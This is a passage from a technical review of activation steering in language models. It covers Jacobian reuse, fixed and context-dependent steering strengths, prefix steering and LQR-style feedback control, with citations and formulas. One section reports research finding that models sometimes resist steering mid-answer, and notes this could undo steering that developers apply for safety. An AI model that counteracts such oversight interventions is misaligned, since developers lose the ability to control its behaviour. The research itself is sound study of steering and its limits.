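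$$f_t(h_t+\delta) - f_t(h_t) - J_0\,\delta \;=\; (J_t - J_0)\,\delta + r_t(\delta)$$

The function carries a subscript because attention reads the key-value cache, so the Jacobian can change even if the activation at the current position does not. Making the push smaller makes the remainder $r_t$ a smaller share of the response, but it does not help with the other term. For a push along $v$, reuse therefore requires that

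$$\eta_t(v) = \frac{\|(J_t-J_0)\,v\|}{\|J_t\,v\|}$$

stays below the tolerance at every token where the operator relies on $J_0$. In the made-up layer with two numbers, $\eta$ reaches 32% for a push along the first coordinate when the state moves from $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 3)$.

### Fifty Jacobians per layer

Skifstad and colleagues wanted to reuse Jacobians because computing them at every token of a large model takes too much time and memory. Their controller relies on a layer's Jacobian staying similar across all the activations the model can reach at that layer. To test this, they sampled 50 Jacobians of each layer of Gemma-2-2B, each computed at the last token of a prompt, and compared them in pairs.

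The comparison uses the singular value decomposition, $J = U\Sigma V^\top$. The matrix measures how much of a push lies along each right singular vector (a column of $V$), multiplies that amount by a singular value from $\Sigma$, and writes the result along the matching left singular vector (a column of $U$). For two Jacobians $W$ and $X$, the similarity score is

$$\mathrm{sim}_m(W,X) = \frac{\|A\|_*}{\|\Sigma_W\|_F\,\|\Sigma_X\|_F}, \qquad A = (U_W\Sigma_W)^\top\,U_X\Sigma_X$$

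Here $\Sigma$ contains only the $m$ largest singular values and $U$ contains their left singular vectors, with $m$ much smaller than the width of the model. $\|A\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $A$, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

For prompts about unrelated concepts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and were lower in the middle ones. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, the scores varied less across layers and were about 0.5 in the middle. Skifstad and colleagues used random orthogonal matrices as a baseline for chance agreement. They also found that each Jacobian has a few dominant singular values and the profile of these values hardly varies between samples. Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern.

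Skifstad and colleagues ran a harder test with specialized and adversarial prompts. They computed scores for code and for legal text in four models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They then compared Jacobians from code prompts with those from Japanese prompts in three models, and with those from adversarial prompts in Gemma-2-2B. Jacobians agreed more within one kind of text than between kinds, but some agreement remained in every comparison. They published these results as heat maps without numbers.

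All of these states come from prompts, not from text the model generated under steering. Neighbouring tokens in one rollout share most of their context, which could make their Jacobians more alike than those of two unrelated prompts. But the pushes that Shih and colleagues found effective were far larger than natural changes, so a steered rollout may reach states that no prompt produces.

### What the similarity score leaves out

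The formula contains $U$ and $\Sigma$ but not $V$. It compares where two Jacobians write their output and how strongly, but not which pushes trigger that output. A counterexample, which is not in the paper, shows what can go wrong. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be perpendicular vectors of length one, and take

$$W = e_1e_1^\top, \qquad X = e_1e_2^\top$$

Both matrices write along $e_1$ with a singular value of 1, so their score is 1. But for a push along $e_1$,

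$$W e_1 = e_1, \qquad X e_1 = 0$$

The first matrix transmits the push in full and the second blocks it. Someone who computed $W$ and reused it where $X$ applies would therefore predict a full response and get none.

The score also doesn't depend on the overall size of either matrix, because the formula divides by the size of both. For example, a Jacobian and three times that Jacobian score 1. The two Jacobians of the made-up layer score 0.997 with $m = 1$, even though reusing the first at the second state gives the 32% error above.

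An equivalent form of the score makes the gap precise. If $W_m$ and $X_m$ are the parts of the two matrices that belong to the $m$ largest singular values, then

$$\mathrm{sim}_m(W,X) = \max_R \frac{\langle W_m R,\; X_m\rangle}{\|W_m\|_F\,\|X_m\|_F}$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and $R$ can be any rotation or reflection of the input space. The score is thus the highest cosine similarity that the two leading parts can reach after someone has rotated the inputs of one to suit the other. A steering vector gets no such rotation. Without it the similarity can only be equal or lower, so at a score of 0.8 one leading part misses the other by at least $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 60\%$ of its size, even after the best rescaling. At 0.5 it misses by at least 87%.

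Low scores don't necessarily rule out reuse, because the leading part is only a small piece of the matrix, and the identity part of a layer's Jacobian is the same in every context. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries $(1.01,\ 1)$ and $(1,\ 1.01)$ have responses to any push that differ by about 1% at most. Yet their score with $m = 1$ is 0, because the largest singular value belongs to the first direction in one matrix and to the second direction in the other. The low scores in the middle layers could partly have this harmless cause, although the dominant singular values that Skifstad and colleagues found make it less likely.

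Their measurements show that a layer's strongest responses tend to lie in overlapping directions across prompts, but not how well a previously computed Jacobian predicts the response to a particular steering vector.

### Measuring responses to the same push

A direct test would use the steering vector at its intended strength. A researcher would compute the Jacobian $J_0$ once, start a steered rollout, and stop at, say, the 10th, 100th and 500th tokens. At each stop, they would run the remaining layers with and without the steering vector, using the same cache, and compare the true difference with the predictions from $J_0$ and from a freshly computed $J_t$. If only the $J_0$ prediction is inaccurate, the Jacobian has drifted; if both are inaccurate, the steering vector is too large for any linearization. The test takes little compute because it requires only the product $J_t v$, not the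 whole matrix.

The test should also cover the whole path from the steered layer to the output, since errors in single layers can add up. If a reused Jacobian mispredicts each layer's response by 5%, the error after twelve layers can reach about 80% when the layer errors all point the same way, and about 17% when they are unrelated.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, come closest to this experiment. The Jacobian lens is an interpretability tool from Anthropic that multiplies an intermediate activation by an average Jacobian and reads the result as a list of words. To explain which directions the lens picks up, Ostrow and colleagues measured how differently a model responds to the same small push in different contexts. For a context $c$, let $G_c$ be the derivative of the last layer's activations with respect to one activation in the middle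 of the network, averaged over the next 128 tokens. The context coherence of a direction $v$ is

$$\rho_c(v) = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}_c\,[G_c v]\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\,\|G_c v\|}$$

The coherence is 1 if the response points the same way in every context and 0 if the responses cancel. With 80 contexts, responses of equal length at right angles to each other would give 0.11. Coherence is computed using the same push in every context, so unlike the similarity score, it detects opposite responses. If one context has the Jacobian $J$ and another has $-J$, their similarity score is 1 but their coherence is 0. Coherence does not detect differences in size, because parallel responses of very different lengths have a coherence of 1. It therefore also fails to detect the counterexample, where a push along $e_1$ produces $e_1$ in one context and nothing in the other.

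Ostrow and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They fitted the lens to 512 Wikipedia articles, took its 50 strongest directions, and measured their coherence on news, dialogues, poems, contract clauses and recipes. In all four models these directions were more coherent than random ones, and coherence fell steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest. It fell most steeply in Qwen3-14B, the largest model, which seems to have fewer directions that work the same way across contexts. The lens is built to favour coherent directions, but the results on new kinds of text show that the coherence is not an artifact of the articles used for fitting.

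So one Jacobian could serve many contexts for pushes along a few shared directions but fail for most others. Ostrow and colleagues did not test ordinary difference-in-means vectors, so it is unknown whether one Jacobian would work for them. They also used existing text, so their derivatives include the effect of a push through the cache but not through the choice of new tokens.

Some context dependence is unavoidable. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt stating that today is opposite day, which requires the model to process everything else differently. In their small version of this problem, tokens reveal a hidden state and a separate key determines whether the revealed state is inverted. When the key inverts half of the observations, the same change to a token has opposite effects in equal numbers of contexts, so an ideal predictor has a context coherence of 0. A trained two-layer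 transformer had a much higher context coherence. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to handle context with directions that do not depend on it. If large models do the same, that would favour reusing one Jacobian across contexts, but the evidence comes from a toy task.

### Using an average Jacobian

An operator limited to one matrix can average the Jacobians from many prompts. *First-Order Steering* uses such an average for Jacobians that describe how an activation responds to the strength of each target behaviour. The average is the matrix with the smallest mean squared distance from the Jacobians of all the samples. For any collection of matrices, the average has half the mean squared error of a randomly picked member. If the responses to a push are equally long and have a context coherence of 0.8, the average response differs from an individual response by 60% of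 the individual response's length, while the response from another random context differs by 85%. Averaging therefore reduces the error, but the error from variation between contexts remains.

The average can also behave unlike any of the Jacobians it is taken over. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ each double one direction and block the other, but their average leaves both unchanged. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of their four models, from 96 texts that included several languages, code and recipes. The singular values of the average differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians.

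*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best-fitting linear model if the activations have a Gaussian distribution, but not in general. For the function $h^3$ and a standard Gaussian input, both equal 3. If the input is always close to either $1$ or $-1$, the average derivative is still about 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1. A small push near either value then has about three times the effect that the line predicts. In Qwen3-8B, the average Jacobian and the fitted slope differed more in earlier layers. The average Jacobian is therefore the safer choice for steering, even if a linear model fitted to recorded activations matches those activations better.

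Yan and colleagues also measured how strongly an activation at one position influences the last layer at later positions. A small share of position pairs carried most of the influence. Most of these pairs were close together or involved one of a few positions that affect many later tokens or gather information from many earlier ones. Keeping only the 10% to 20% of positions with the most influence made the Jacobian lens better at reading out the right concepts. An average over all positions may therefore differ greatly from the Jacobian at an ordinary token, in both size and direction.

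*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) compares the average Jacobian with the exact one for each state. It multiplies each matrix by the whole activation and compares the result with the model's true output. The KL divergence measures how far the resulting token probabilities are from the true ones, so lower is better. The rank, which is also better when lower, is the expected concept's position in the list of words, averaged over six sets of test prompts.

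| Model | KL divergence, average / exact | Cosine similarity, average / exact | Rank, average / exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.4 / 6.8 | 0.41 / 0.37 | 462 / 466 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.3 / 4.1 | 0.49 / 0.40 | 251 / 461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.7 / 3.3 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 24 / 187 |

The exact Jacobian came 30% to 43% closer to the true probabilities, but the average Jacobian matched the direction of the output better and usually ranked the concepts higher. If Jacobians hardly changed between contexts, the two columns would be almost equal. The comparison does not show which matrix better predicts the effect of a push, because a Jacobian describes how the output changes and need not reproduce the output itself when multiplied by the whole activation. For example, multiplying the normalization step's Jacobian by the activation gives zero.

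### Two other findings called linearity

Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reproduces a model's output using a detached Jacobian, with a relative error below $10^{-13}$, but each input has its own matrix. Exactness at one input is little evidence that the same matrix will be accurate at another. For example, holding one factor of $f(h) = h\cdot h$ constant at $h = 3$ gives the linear map $3h$, which correctly returns 9 at $h = 3$ but returns 12 instead of 16 at $h = 4$. Golden also reuses one such matrix to steer towards the Golden Gate Bridge, which shows only that the matrix can supply a useful direction in a new context.

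Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, compared Jacobians at different layers and token positions. They removed the identity part first, so it could not create agreement by itself. Their test takes the leading singular vectors of one Jacobian and checks whether they also fit another:

$$A = U_{l'}^\top\,J_l\,V_{l'}$$

If the Jacobians of layers $l$ and $l'$ share their singular vectors, $A$ is nearly diagonal, with the singular values of $J_l$ along the diagonal. Skifstad and colleagues adapted their score from this test but left out $V$. In the counterexample, where their score is 1, the original test gives $A = e_1^\top(e_1e_1^\top)e_2 = 0$, so it detects the mismatch.

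Coupling between layers does not imply that a Jacobian carries over to another context. All layers could share one set of directions in one text and a different set in another. Coupling would then be perfect within each text, but a Jacobian from the first would be useless in the second. Conversely, each layer's Jacobian could stay the same across contexts without resembling any other layer's. The comparison between token positions is more relevant to reuse, particularly if a researcher repeated it on generated text with the layer fixed.

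*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that as language models get larger, much smaller linear models increasingly capture how their activations change from layer to layer. This finding is also about local behaviour, so a larger model could be easier to linearize at every state and still need a different linear model at each one.

### Jacobians along a generated text

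Published work has come close to the decisive experiment but has not run it. *Chaos in reason* computes exact Jacobians of the MLP and normalization steps in a trained model as the model reasons step by step. For each Jacobian, it measures the maximum stretch of a disturbance and the average stretch over all directions. Two Jacobians can stretch disturbances by the same amounts but act on completely different directions, so these measurements cannot show whether one could replace the other.

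*FishBack* (2026) provides the one direct comparison between reusing and recomputing a Jacobian, but only for repeated steering of a single state. It moves an activation in 30 steps, using an approximate Jacobian computed at the starting point and updating only the parts that depend on the current output. Recomputing the Jacobian at every step took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results, because the random error in each new estimate outweighed the drift that recomputing was meant to correct. Reuse can therefore be more accurate over short distances when new estimates are noisy. This may not hold when generating 30 tokens, which changes the context as well as the activation.

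Reusing a steering direction in a new context is less demanding than reusing the full Jacobian. The vectors in *Power Steering* came from the Jacobian of a single prompt but changed the answers to many other questions. That may be enough for an operator who uses a fixed steering vector and makes no numerical prediction. A controller that derives its gains from the old Jacobian also depends on that Jacobian to predict the size of the response roughly correctly.

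## What a fixed steering vector does over a long output

For a fixed steering vector $v$ to keep its intended effect through a long output, four premises have to hold:

- The direction keeps its meaning. A push along $v$ promotes the target behaviour at token 500 much as it did in the texts used to build the vector.
- Each push stays within range. One strength has to suit every token, without being too weak at some and damaging at others. An operator who also wants to predict the size of the effect needs every push to stay within the valid range of the linearization.
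- The accumulated shifts stay bounded. Earlier pushes leave traces in the key-value cache and in the text, and these must not build up until the text breaks down. The scalar map settled under a constant push of 0.02 but not under one of 0.03.
- The model does not correct against the push.

### One direction in changing contexts

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, steered verb tense and aspect (the difference between "drives" and "is driving") in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They added the vector at the newest position at every generation step. They counted a sentence as a success if a classifier found the target form and the sentence had a verb and no loops. With the best layer and strength for each setting, steering tense succeeded in 94% and 96% of open-ended sentences, and steering aspect in 66% and 51%. Success rates were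 lower, ranging from 18% (for aspect) to 73% (for tense), when the model had to follow examples in the prompt by repeating a sentence or changing its tense or aspect. The prompts in these tasks often called for a verb form that conflicted with the steering.

Successful steering also changed the meaning of the output along with its grammar. In one case, steering towards the present tense turned a sentence about a sunset into one about a 25-year-old vegetarian. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, steered and unsteered outputs scored 0.56 for open-ended sentences, and 0.69 and 0.77 for the two tasks with examples.

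In a small case study with three sentences per task, Klerings and colleagues found that the effect of the same vector depended on where they added it. They asked Llama to repeat "It is snowing" while steering it towards the past tense. Steering at the generated token just before the verb produced "It was snowing." Steering at the first token of the verb changed nothing, and steering the final tokens during generation produced a sentence that began "It was a day". The model determines the tense of a sentence at one or two tokens, so a tense vector can change the tense only there and mostly adds side effects at all other tokens.

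*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) trains a network to compute a separate displacement for each token instead of adding one vector everywhere. The displacements at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.294, while a fixed vector would give 1. A single direction may still work, because this average implies that a typical displacement has a cosine similarity of about 0.54 with the average direction, which is a substantial shared component. Nearby tokens received more similar displacements. Displacements at prompt tokens were also more similar to each other than to those at generated tokens, so a vector that suits the prompt may work less well on the output.

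One explanation for such differences is that concepts overlap. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with more concepts than dimensions cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all others. Steering towards one concept therefore also affects others, and the mix of concepts already present determines whether these side effects help or hinder. To test this, they measured each prompt's natural change, the difference between its activations with and without an instruction to express the concept. They also recorded the steering strength at which the concept first appeared. Prompts with similar natural changes did not respond at similar strengths (the correlation was −0.034 in Gemma-2B). The test compares prompts, not positions within one rollout, but the mix of concepts also changes as a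 text changes subject.

### How strong a push each position tolerates

Gao and colleagues also measured how much steering a model tolerates at different positions. They raised the strength of a difference-in-means vector until most outputs became incoherent:

| Steered positions | Limit in Gemma-2B | Limit in Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
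| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

The limit on steering strength was 10 to 16 times higher for a single prompt token than for the whole prompt. Steering every output token had the same limit as steering one prompt token, so the damage doesn't simply add up over positions. However, these outputs were at most 32 tokens long, and the round numbers suggest that the limits are coarse estimates. A strength that is safe for 32 tokens could still ruin a 500-token answer. Below the limit, as strength increased, the share of outputs that expressed the concept rose and then fell, while the share of incoherent outputs kept rising.

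The right strength also depends on the norm of the activations. Klerings and colleagues needed strengths of 5 to 25 in Llama but 100 to 250 in Qwen, whose activations have larger norms, and the best strength tended to increase with depth. Setting the strength as a fraction of the activation's norm corrects for these differences, but not for differences in how much steering each token needs.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction fixed and compute the strength from each activation:

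$$u_{\ell,t} = \big(c_\ell^\top h_{\ell,t} + b_\ell\big)\,d_\ell$$

Here $d_\ell$ is the steering vector at layer $\ell$. The "sensing vector" $c_\ell$ and the constant $b_\ell$ are learned from about ten examples of the desired output. If $c_\ell$ is zero, the push is the same at every token. If $c_\ell = -K\,d_\ell$ and $b_\ell = K s^*$, the formula becomes the fixed-model feedback rule with setpoint $s^*$ and gain $K$.

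They compared this method with a fixed strength on 11 tasks, using the same directions, four models and 50 test prompts per task. Average accuracy rose from 65% to 87% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 88% in Llama-3.1-70B. The gains were concentrated in certain tasks:

| Task | Fixed strength | Context-dependent strength |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5% | 93.8% |
| Step-by-step mathematics | 42.0% | 76.0% |
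| Translation into Chinese or French | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| Answering questions truthfully | 58.5% | 79.5% |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Refusing toxic requests | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Ornate vocabulary | 81.8% | 77.0% |

A fixed strength was enough for sentiment and style, perhaps because these need similar steering at every token. Mathematics and translation need different steering at different points in the answer. Hsu and colleagues also had a model fill in several fields of a structured document using one sentiment vector. When the strength varied with context, the same vector made one field positive and another negative.

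The fixed version shares one strength across all layers, while the other learns separate values for each layer, so some of the gain may come from the per-layer values and not from the context. A simpler adaptive method, which scales a fixed strength by a classifier's output at each layer, did no better overall than a fixed strength. Even random directions steered Qwen2.5-7B with an average accuracy of 72% when their strength depended on the context, compared with 32% at a fixed strength. Good steering results are therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the behaviour.

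### Whether repeated pushes build up

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations. They kept the cache between turns, so entries altered by steering in earlier turns stayed available. They scored the replies jointly on fluency and expression of the target concept. With an ordinary difference-in-means vector, the score fell from 36% to 10% as the replies got stuck in repetition loops. With a filtered vector, it fell only from 93% to 80%.

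The filter keeps the part of the vector that lies along directions in which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. This is meant to remove incidental features such as topic or writing style. To test this, Xenos and colleagues built vectors for ten concepts from training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The unfiltered vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction of that topic, and its steering score fell by 46% compared with balanced data. The filtered vector had a similarity of 0.07, and its score fell by only 12%.

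So unwanted content in the vector, rather than the target concept, may build up over a conversation. The conversation test can't establish this, because the ordinary vector already performed much worse in the first turn. It does show that results from one turn can poorly predict results over twenty. The effects of repeated steering don't always build up, though. Vitenko found neither fading nor obvious damage through the 50th paragraph.

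Another remedy is to weaken the push as the text gets longer. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used the schedule

$$c_t = c_0\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^{k}$$

where $t$ counts generated tokens. With $c_0 = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the strength falls to 50 after two tokens and to about 3 after eight. The steering vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time. Xie chose a feature associated with reasoning, and after each push rescaled the activation to its original length.

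At a constant strength of 600, Gemma-2-2B wrote nothing but "Since Since Since". A constant strength of 200 preserved some accuracy but did worse than the decaying schedule. Slow decay, with $k$ at 1 or 2, also hurt accuracy. The best $k$ was 3 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and 4 on another set. On GSM8K, decaying steering raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B from 22% to 52%, counting an answer as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in the output. Adding just the word "to" to the prompt gave 51.6%, and eight worked examples gave 70%. Steering seems to have acted mainly as a trigger word that helped the model start a worked solution, after which further steering interfered.

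### Steering only the first tokens

Zhu and Zhu extend this idea with Prefix Steering, which starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after one or five tokens. They compared it with steering throughout generation in two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three tasks measured whether the model refused harmful requests, wrote positively and wrote politely. In the other two, the model solved mathematics problems and had to give the answer on the last line, either in a box command or in plain text. For each model and task, they chose the layer and strength that gave the most control on a tuning set while keeping at least 80% of the model's general ability.

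Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more accuracy. Full steering gave stronger control in some settings but reduced accuracy more. The mathematics tasks are the best evidence that the effect lasts, because the required format appears only after the reasoning, in outputs of up to 4,096 tokens. Ordinary prompting worked well for boxed answers, which the models seem to prefer, but steering worked better for plain ones. On OLMo 3 7B, two decaying schedules and two adaptive methods sometimes gave more control than steering a short prefix, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy.

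These results measure whether steering produced the intended behaviour, not whether a linearization was accurate. The strengths tested were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical activation length. At a strength of 10, a linear model of one normalization step overestimates the effect of a push at right angles to the activation by a factor of about ten. A short prefix can therefore work well even where a linear prediction of its effect would be very inaccurate.

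### How one push can stand in for a prompt token

Zhu and Zhu explain the lasting effect by comparing a push with an extra word in the prompt. Consider one attention head as it processes a later token. Let $N$ be the sum of the values at all other positions, each multiplied by its attention weight before normalization, and let $D$ be the sum of those weights. The last prompt token has weight $a_1$ and value $v_1$, and an added prompt token would have weight $a_2$ and value $v_2$. The outputs with the added token and with a push on the existing one are

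$$o_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{N + a_1v_1 + a_2v_2}{D + a_1 + a_2}, \qquad o_{\text{steer}} = \frac{N + a'v'}{D + a'}$$

where $a'$ and $v'$ are the weight and value of the existing token after the push. The outputs are equal if

$$a' = a_1 + a_2, \qquad v' = \frac{a_1v_1 + a_2v_2}{a_1+a_2}$$

If the existing token has weight 2 and the added token has weight 1, for example, the push must raise the existing token's weight to 3 and change its value to two thirds of its original value plus one third of the added token's. A single push can do both if some direction in activation space changes how well the key matches the query without changing the value. One part of the push sets the value, and the other moves along that direction until the weight is right.

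The attention weights depend on the later token's query, so a push that matches for one token need not match for the next. Zhu and Zhu proved that the match still holds if the query changes only at right angles to one or two particular directions. In a head with 128-dimensional queries, the query can therefore change freely in at least 126 dimensions. For other changes, the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the set of queries that preserve the match. That set can shrink with more prompt tokens or more steered positions, and the measured errors in OLMo 3 7B tended to grow with both.

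The same analysis shows how strong a single push must be to replace many weaker ones. If full steering adds $\lambda v$ at a set of positions $S$, the matching strength at one position $j$ in that set is

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

This is exact if the push does not change the attention weights. Among the strengths tested for a single push in place of 128 steered positions, $\beta^*$ gave the smallest average error. If all 128 positions received equal attention, the single push would have to be 128 times as strong. A push one tenth as long as the activation would then grow to almost 13 times the activation's length.

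The theorems cover one head in one layer. They assume that every activation stays at its value from before the intervention and that the prompted and steered models receive the same continuation. During generation, the steering vector also changes activations in later layers and the choice of tokens. There may be no single vector that matches the prompt's effect on all heads at once. The theorems therefore show that a steering vector can imitate a prompt locally, but not that the two lead to the same text.

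Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the effect continues after steering stops because of the altered internal state or because of the text already generated. Their refusal example suggests the text is responsible, since the model, when steered at the last prompt token, wrote "Sorry" and continued with a refusal. The text is a harder explanation to support when an answer format appears only after long reasoning, unless steering also changed the wording of the reasoning. One could test this by giving an unsteered model the first 20 tokens of a steered answer. If it produced the required format as often as the steered model, the altered cached state would not be needed to explain the effect.

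### When the model corrects itself

Steering can also provoke a response that works against it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering every generated token towards an unrelated topic. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain probability while being steered towards body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation of probability, even though the steering was still on.

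The vectors again came from sparse autoencoders. The researchers set each vector's strength so that first attempts scored an average of about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another language model split each answer into attempts wherever the text explicitly restarted, and scored each attempt. In 4,877 steered answers, Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt 7.4% of the time. In 3.8% of all answers, the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models stayed below 1%, and 7,892 unsteered answers contained no restarts. Vectors built by contrasting Wikipedia texts gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect is not limited to sparse autoencoders. The counts exclude any correction the model makes without announcing it.

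To look for a cause of self-correction, McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their prompt and answers that belonged to another prompt. Setting these features to zero reduced the share of answers with several attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and barely changed the quality of first attempts. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce successful corrections. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction but account for only part of it.

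Much of what triggers a correction is the off-topic text itself. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these corrections succeeded. Continued steering made corrections rarer and less likely to succeed. The steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of comparable cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded.

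The text already in context explains less of what happens after a restart. With steering on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance without any prefix and 30.4 after an on-topic passage from an unsteered model. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5, so on-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the model's own correction being a more effective context than ordinary on-topic text, or from internal features such as the 26 helping to counteract the steering.

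A linearization around the unsteered rollout cannot predict these restarts. The unsteered model never restarted, so the restart rate has its minimum at zero strength. The slope there is zero, as with cross-entropy, so the linearization predicts no restarts at any strength. The actual rate rises with strength, peaks just below the level at which first attempts score 30, and falls when the text becomes too incoherent for the model to correct. Restarts are a reaction to off-topic text, which the unsteered rollout does not contain. The Jacobians along that rollout describe only how a push changes the next token of a good answer.

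Instructions can make self-correction more common. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the share of answers with several attempts to 31.7%. Self-correction could protect a model against someone who tampers with its activations, but it could also undo steering that developers use for safety. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering for honesty or against harmful content, so it is unknown how often models resist those kinds of steering.

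### Three kinds of failure in a plot

An operator can tell fading, oversteering and self-correction apart by plotting the effect against token position. The effect at position $t$ is the average score for the target behaviour with steering minus the average without it. The plot also needs a curve for fluency, and some single rollouts next to the average:

| Failure | Average effect | Fluency | Single rollouts |
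|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | Declines gradually towards zero | Stays near the unsteered level | Drift back towards ordinary text |
| Oversteering | May stay high, then collapse | Falls as the text gets longer | Enter loops or lose coherence |
| Self-correction | Dips slightly | Mostly normal, apart from the restart | Drop suddenly, each at its own position |

Averaging the steering effect across answers can hide self-correction almost completely. If 3.8% of answers return to the topic and lose the effect entirely, the average falls by only about 3.8%. If many answers restart at different positions, the average declines smoothly, as if the effect were fading gradually in each answer. Aligning the answers at the restart instead of at the first token would show the sudden drop.

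A low effect in the middle of an answer doesn't necessarily mean that the effect is fading. In the formatting tasks of Prefix Steering, the score for the answer format would be zero throughout the reasoning and jump at the last line. Answers also differ in length, so only the long ones reach the right-hand side of the plot, and a change there may reflect which answers are left.

Repeating the plot at a higher steering strength helps distinguish the cases. Stronger steering should restore at least part of an effect that has faded, but it makes oversteering worse. With increasing strength, self-correction becomes more common at first, then disappears as the text loses coherence.

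## Feedback control built on a linear model computed once

A feedback controller whose gains come from a fixed linear model responds to the error it measures, so it can come close to its target even when the model is inaccurate. How much inaccuracy it tolerates depends on what it measures and how strongly it reacts.

### Why feedback tolerates a wrong model

Suppose an operator wants to hold the scalar map $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + 0.1x_t^2 + u_t$ at 0.3. The linear model calls for a constant push of 0.03, which makes the true state grow without limit. Now the operator adds a correction to the same push:

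$$u_t = 0.03 + 0.5\,(0.3 - x_t)$$

The state settles at 0.317, within 6% of the target. The operator's model is as wrong as before, but the push now shrinks as soon as the state rises above 0.3.

The model can also be wrong about the strength of a push. If we ignore the squared term and each push has $g$ times its expected effect, deviations from the resting point are multiplied by $0.9 - 0.5g$ at each step. They die out for any $g$ between −0.2 and 3.8, so the controller stays stable even if pushes are almost four times as strong as the model predicts. Above that range, each correction overshoots by more than the last. Below it, pushes work backwards and each correction makes the error larger.

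However, a feedback controller corrects only the quantity it measures. If it measures the projection onto a feature direction and holds it at its setpoint, it cannot detect that the projection has stopped matching the behaviour. Braun's vectors moved the answers' logits in the wrong direction on about a third of questions, and holding the projection exactly at its setpoint would not have revealed this.

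### A-LQR step by step

Skifstad and colleagues call their controller A-LQR, after the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method for finding the least costly corrections to a linear system. Before generation, they compute the difference in means between desired and undesired texts at every layer $k$. Its length is $\mu_k$, and $v_k$ is the same vector scaled to length one. The setpoint for the projection $v_k^\top h_k$ is

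$$s_k^* = \lambda\,\mu_k$$

The operator chooses one number $\lambda$ for all layers. The distance between the groups varies widely with depth, and multiplying $\lambda$ by $\mu_k$ adjusts each layer's setpoint for that variation.

The setpoint is measured from zero, not from the average of either group. For example, if the average projection is 7 for harmless texts and 4 for toxic ones, $\mu_k$ is 3 and a $\lambda$ of 2 gives a setpoint of 6. The controller would push an average harmless text slightly towards the toxic side. Therefore $\lambda$ has no fixed meaning, and the operator has to tune it.

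The next step is the linear model. Skifstad and colleagues take the average activation of the desired texts at each layer, $\bar h_k$, as the operating point and compute the Jacobian $J_k$ of the layer there. They treat only the last token's activation as the state and hold everything else constant. Near the operating path, a deviation $\delta_k = h_k - \bar h_k$ then follows

$$\delta_{k+1} \approx J_k\,\delta_k + u_k$$

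The regulator chooses the pushes that minimize a total cost, which adds up penalties for deviations and for pushes:

$$\delta_\ell^\top Q_\ell\,\delta_\ell + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell-1}\big(\delta_k^\top Q\,\delta_k + u_k^\top R\,u_k\big)$$

A larger $Q$ demands closer tracking and a larger $R$ demands gentler pushes. The solution comes from the Riccati recursion, which starts at the last layer with $S_\ell = Q_\ell$ and works backwards:

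$$K_k = (S_{k+1}+R)^{-1}S_{k+1}J_k, \qquad S_k = Q + J_k^\top S_{k+1}(J_k - K_k)$$

The matrix $S_k$ gives the total cost that a deviation at layer $k$ will cause from there on if the controller responds optimally.

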